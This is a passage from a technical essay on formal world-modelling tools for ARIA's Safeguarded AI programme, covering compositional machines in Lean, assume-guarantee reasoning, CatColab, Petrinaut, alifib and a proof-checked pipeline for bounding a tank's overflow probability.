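  out   := fun s => g.out s.2

def tank : Machine Int Int where
  State := Int
  next  := fun (level inflow : Int) =>
    if 8 ≤ level then level + inflow - 2 else level + inflow
  out   := fun (level : Int) => if 8 ≤ level then 2 else 0

def twoTanks : Machine Int Int := series tank tank
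```

`series` joins any two machines whose interfaces match, not only water tanks. If both tanks start empty and the first receives one unit per step, the first eventually alternates between 7 and 8, as before. The second alternates between 6 and 8 because it receives water two units at a time.

Proofs can combine in the same way. Suppose a tank starts at 9 or lower and never receives more than two units in a step. From 7 or lower it can rise to at most 9, and from 8 or higher the drain removes at least as much as flows in. The tank therefore never exceeds 9, and it never releases more than two units in a step. This keeps the next tank's inflow within the same limit, so the same short proof covers a chain of a thousand tanks.

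This is assume-guarantee reasoning. If a pump returned the second tank's outflow to the first, on top of the original inflow, the first tank could receive three units in a step. The argument would then fail, as it should, because water would enter the pair of tanks and never leave. *A double operadic approach to assume-guarantee reasoning* (Myers, 2025) studies the general algebra of certifying coupled systems this way.

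The word "double" refers to a second kind of relation, in which a map takes the states of one system to states of another and is consistent with how both behave. For example, a clock alternates between tick and tock. One map takes the clock to the first tank, sending tick to 8 and tock to 7, and another takes it to the second tank, sending tick to 6 and tock to 8. At tick the first tank releases two units, which raises the second from 6 to 8. At tock the first releases none, and the second drains back to 6. The two maps therefore combine into a map from the clock to the pair of tanks, which proves that the pair has a repeating cycle.

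Libkind and Myers treat steady states, Lyapunov functions and simplified versions of a system as maps too, so a theorem about combining maps applies to all of them. They also warn that one can't always work out everything about a whole system from its parts.

Lean handles this example easily because of the same feature of dependent types that made the type `World` possible. The theory is more general than `Machine`. It treats Petri nets, differential equations and Markov decision processes alike and provides ways to translate between them.

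### Drawing models together

CatColab, a web tool from the Topos Institute, makes some of these ideas available to ordinary modellers. *CatColab v0.5* (2026) added a way to join Petri nets, and *CatColab v0.6* (2026) did the same for stock-flow diagrams, which show quantities and the flows between them. The user joins two diagrams by declaring that they share a stock. For example, a hydrologist's model of a river and an engineer's model of a tank could share the water in a reservoir.

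CatColab originally treated each model as a category. Patterson (2026), in *0001 Set-theoretic models of double theories*, concludes that this isn't useful for many quantitative models, including systems of differential equations, and proposes plain sets for them. Category theory can still describe how such models combine. But world models consist largely of quantitative parts, and the diagram shows only the outer structure of those parts.

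### Proof infrastructure for AI agents

Ammann has few objections to the logic of existing proof assistants, but argues that the software was built by and for people and won't suit large numbers of AI agents working on proofs that may be orders of magnitude longer than today's.

One problem is that proof assistants keep everything in text files. Suppose one agent raises the tank's valve threshold from 8 to 9 while another proves that the level never exceeds 8. They edit different lines, so ordinary version control merges both changes. Lean catches the conflict at the next build and reports it as an error somewhere inside a proof. Ammann would store models and proofs as structured objects in a database. The database would accept a change only if the required proofs still held, and would otherwise identify the constraint that the change broke.

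The other complaints are about speed. Agents shouldn't have to queue for one serial kernel, and adding a fact shouldn't force the system to recheck everything. Each agent should have its own copy of the project, explore its own branches and merge the results later, keeping a record of the branches that failed.

These complaints seem right about what agents need but overstate Lean's shortcomings. The agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem worked in Lean and coordinated through Prove2Me, which suggests that developers can add much of what is missing on top of an existing kernel.

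Ammann wants to keep three things from proof assistants: small trusted kernels, dependent type theory, and the separation of trusted from untrusted code. All three would go into Kolm, a decentralised database that checks proofs as agents build them. Dalrymple, who has since left the programme, describes Kolm in *Alignment with Awakening*, a July 2026 interview from The Cognitive Revolution. The plan is for Lean users to call Kolm as a tactic, and for Kolm to accept theorems that Lean has already checked.

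Anyone relying on such a theorem would then have to trust both systems. In *Formal Reasoning using Distributed Assertions*, Al Wardani, Chaudhuri and Miller propose that each shared result identify the tool that checked it, so that each user can decide which tools to trust.

### What has changed and what exists

The programme runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. It had set aside £18 million for a non-profit organisation to develop specialised machine learning, but ARIA cancelled that strand and moved the money to the modelling tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire the same abilities anyway.

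Cybersecurity is now the first application. Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a verified firewall for the internet connections on which power grids and water systems depend. Verified components, including the seL4 kernel, have already withstood sustained attacks in an American military programme that tested them on a crewed helicopter. But seL4's proof is in Isabelle, so success with software wouldn't show that world models need a new language.

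The theory work has also narrowed. ARIA lists 22 theory projects, and Myers was supposed to combine their results. Baez reports in Azimuth's *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025) that Dalrymple cut all but a few teams from the main project and let the others pursue their own ideas. The remaining work covered software for programming with categories, the double operadic theory, and example applications. Myers, Libkind and others were to write a 300-page account by September 2026. Baez was an outside observer and apologises for any errors, but Dalrymple confirmed the deadline in July. Dalrymple also said there was nothing for anyone to try yet on world modelling, and expected useful tools at the end of 2027.

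One of the pieces that already run is alifib, an experimental proof assistant in which programs are diagrams. AI agents can use it too. The introduction to alifib in the ARIA SgAI Notebook, the programme's blog, uses a rule that turns the letters "ab" into "ba". Applying the rule three times turns "abab" into "bbaa", and alifib keeps all three steps as a larger diagram, which its kernel has checked. An auditor can therefore inspect what a program did as well as what its author wrote. The other examples are also small, such as calculating 57 × (12 + 30).

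Petrinaut, from the company HASH, is closer to world modelling. A September 2026 post in the ARIA SgAI Notebook uses it to model a customer's nitrogen tank as a Petri net, which represents resources as tokens that events consume and produce. In one version, the supplier sends a delivery after every 8 units the customer uses. But nitrogen also boils off, so the tank can run dry before the customer has used 8, and then the supplier never sends more. Searching every state the model can reach exposes deadlocks like this.

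Petrinaut's full language, stochastic dynamic coloured Petri nets, lets tokens carry data that change continuously and randomly. Dutch aerospace researchers developed the language in the early 2000s to estimate the risk of mid-air collisions. The exhaustive search works only if the number of states is finite. According to the post, extending its guarantees to continuous, random models is an open research problem, and for now those models mostly support simulation.

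### Combining the tools

One project can use a specialised tool to build the model and search for a certificate, and a proof assistant to check the certificate, as Lean checked the potentials in LeanPlan. This could work as follows for the tank whose drain fails one time in a hundred.

An engineer draws the tank in a modelling tool. If the drawing is wrong, for example because the real drain stays stuck once it fails but the drawn one can recover, no later step will reveal the error.

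A program then translates the drawing into a table of levels and probabilities, and mistakes in this step are easy to miss. In one of the nitrogen models, the customer draws product at a rate of 0.8 per hour. A faulty translator might turn that into a probability of 0.8 in each one-hour step. With the model's random delays, the probability of at least one draw in an hour is actually 1 − e^(−0.8), or about 0.55. If the solver and Lean both receive the same faulty table, Lean will accept a valid proof about the wrong system.

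Next, optimisation software looks for a number V for each level and a limit c on how much the expected value of V can grow in one step. In units of a hundred-millionth, it might return 1, 103, 10,203, 1,010,101 and 100,000,000 for levels 7 to 11, and 102 for c. These are rounded values of 99^(x−11), the certificate from before. Rounding makes V grow very slightly at level 8, but c leaves plenty of room. If the solver had returned bad numbers, Lean would reject them at this point:

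```lean
example :
    103 ≤ 1 + 102 ∧                                     -- level 7
    99 * 1 + 10203 ≤ 100 * (103 + 102) ∧                -- level 8
    99 * 103 + 1010101 ≤ 100 * (10203 + 102) ∧          -- level 9
    99 * 10203 + 100000000 ≤ 100 * (1010101 + 102) := by -- level 10
  norm_num
```

For levels 8 to 10, multiplying both sides by 100 removes the fractions.

So far this is only arithmetic. Somebody must also prove in Lean, once, that numbers meeting these conditions limit the probability of an overflow. For 1,000 steps the limit is (103 + 1,000 × 102)/100,000,000, again about 0.00102. The theorem needs a condition for every level in the table, so applying it in Lean ensures that none is left out. A script outside Lean that only checks a list of inequalities would not detect a missing one.

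Finally, when the modelling tool reports the result to the engineer, it could leave out a qualification, such as the limit of 1,000 steps or the condition that failures stay rare whatever has happened before.

The best way to protect the second step is to define the drawing language inside Lean as a deep embedding. Users could then prove in Lean that the table matches the drawing, though they would still have to trust the program that reads the drawing's file.

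### Comparing the options

The programme aims to make its language more expressive than any existing modelling language, but has not yet done so. Lean's logic can already state models with continuous levels, random noise or sets of distributions, but Lean lacks some of the general theorems people would need to reason about them. A combined pipeline can cover only what both its modelling tool and its proof assistant can express.

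The evidence on existing libraries clearly favours proof assistants. Mathlib already has both calculus and probability. Ammann promises a library of results about composition, which mathlib users would also want, but gives no figure for its size.

Specialised tools such as model checkers are better at automation when the model is finite, because they need no invariant. For harder models, AI agents have a strong record in Lean, though mostly in mathematics and software. No test seems to have compared both kinds of tool on the same world model, so a general ranking would be a guess.

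AI systems can learn from years of public Lean code, while a new language starts with almost none. This shortage probably matters, although no experiment isolates its effect. A model can still learn a small language from its manual, with help from a checker's error messages. Dalrymple hopes that AI companies will train on ARIA's tools, which the programme will release as open source. A pipeline avoids most of the problem because the agents can write their proofs in Lean.

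Readability is the hardest to judge. Topos Institute's *CatColab* sets out the aim of letting anyone "from citizen to scientist" contribute in a language they find comfortable, and a diagram surely makes a better first impression than a page of Lean. But in HASH's model of a truck fleet, each truck is a token with 19 fields of data, and the diagram doesn't show the equations for brake wear and breakdowns, which an auditor would still have to read. It would be easy to test readability by planting the same error in a diagram and a Lean version of the same tank model, giving each to a different group of engineers, and seeing which group finds it.
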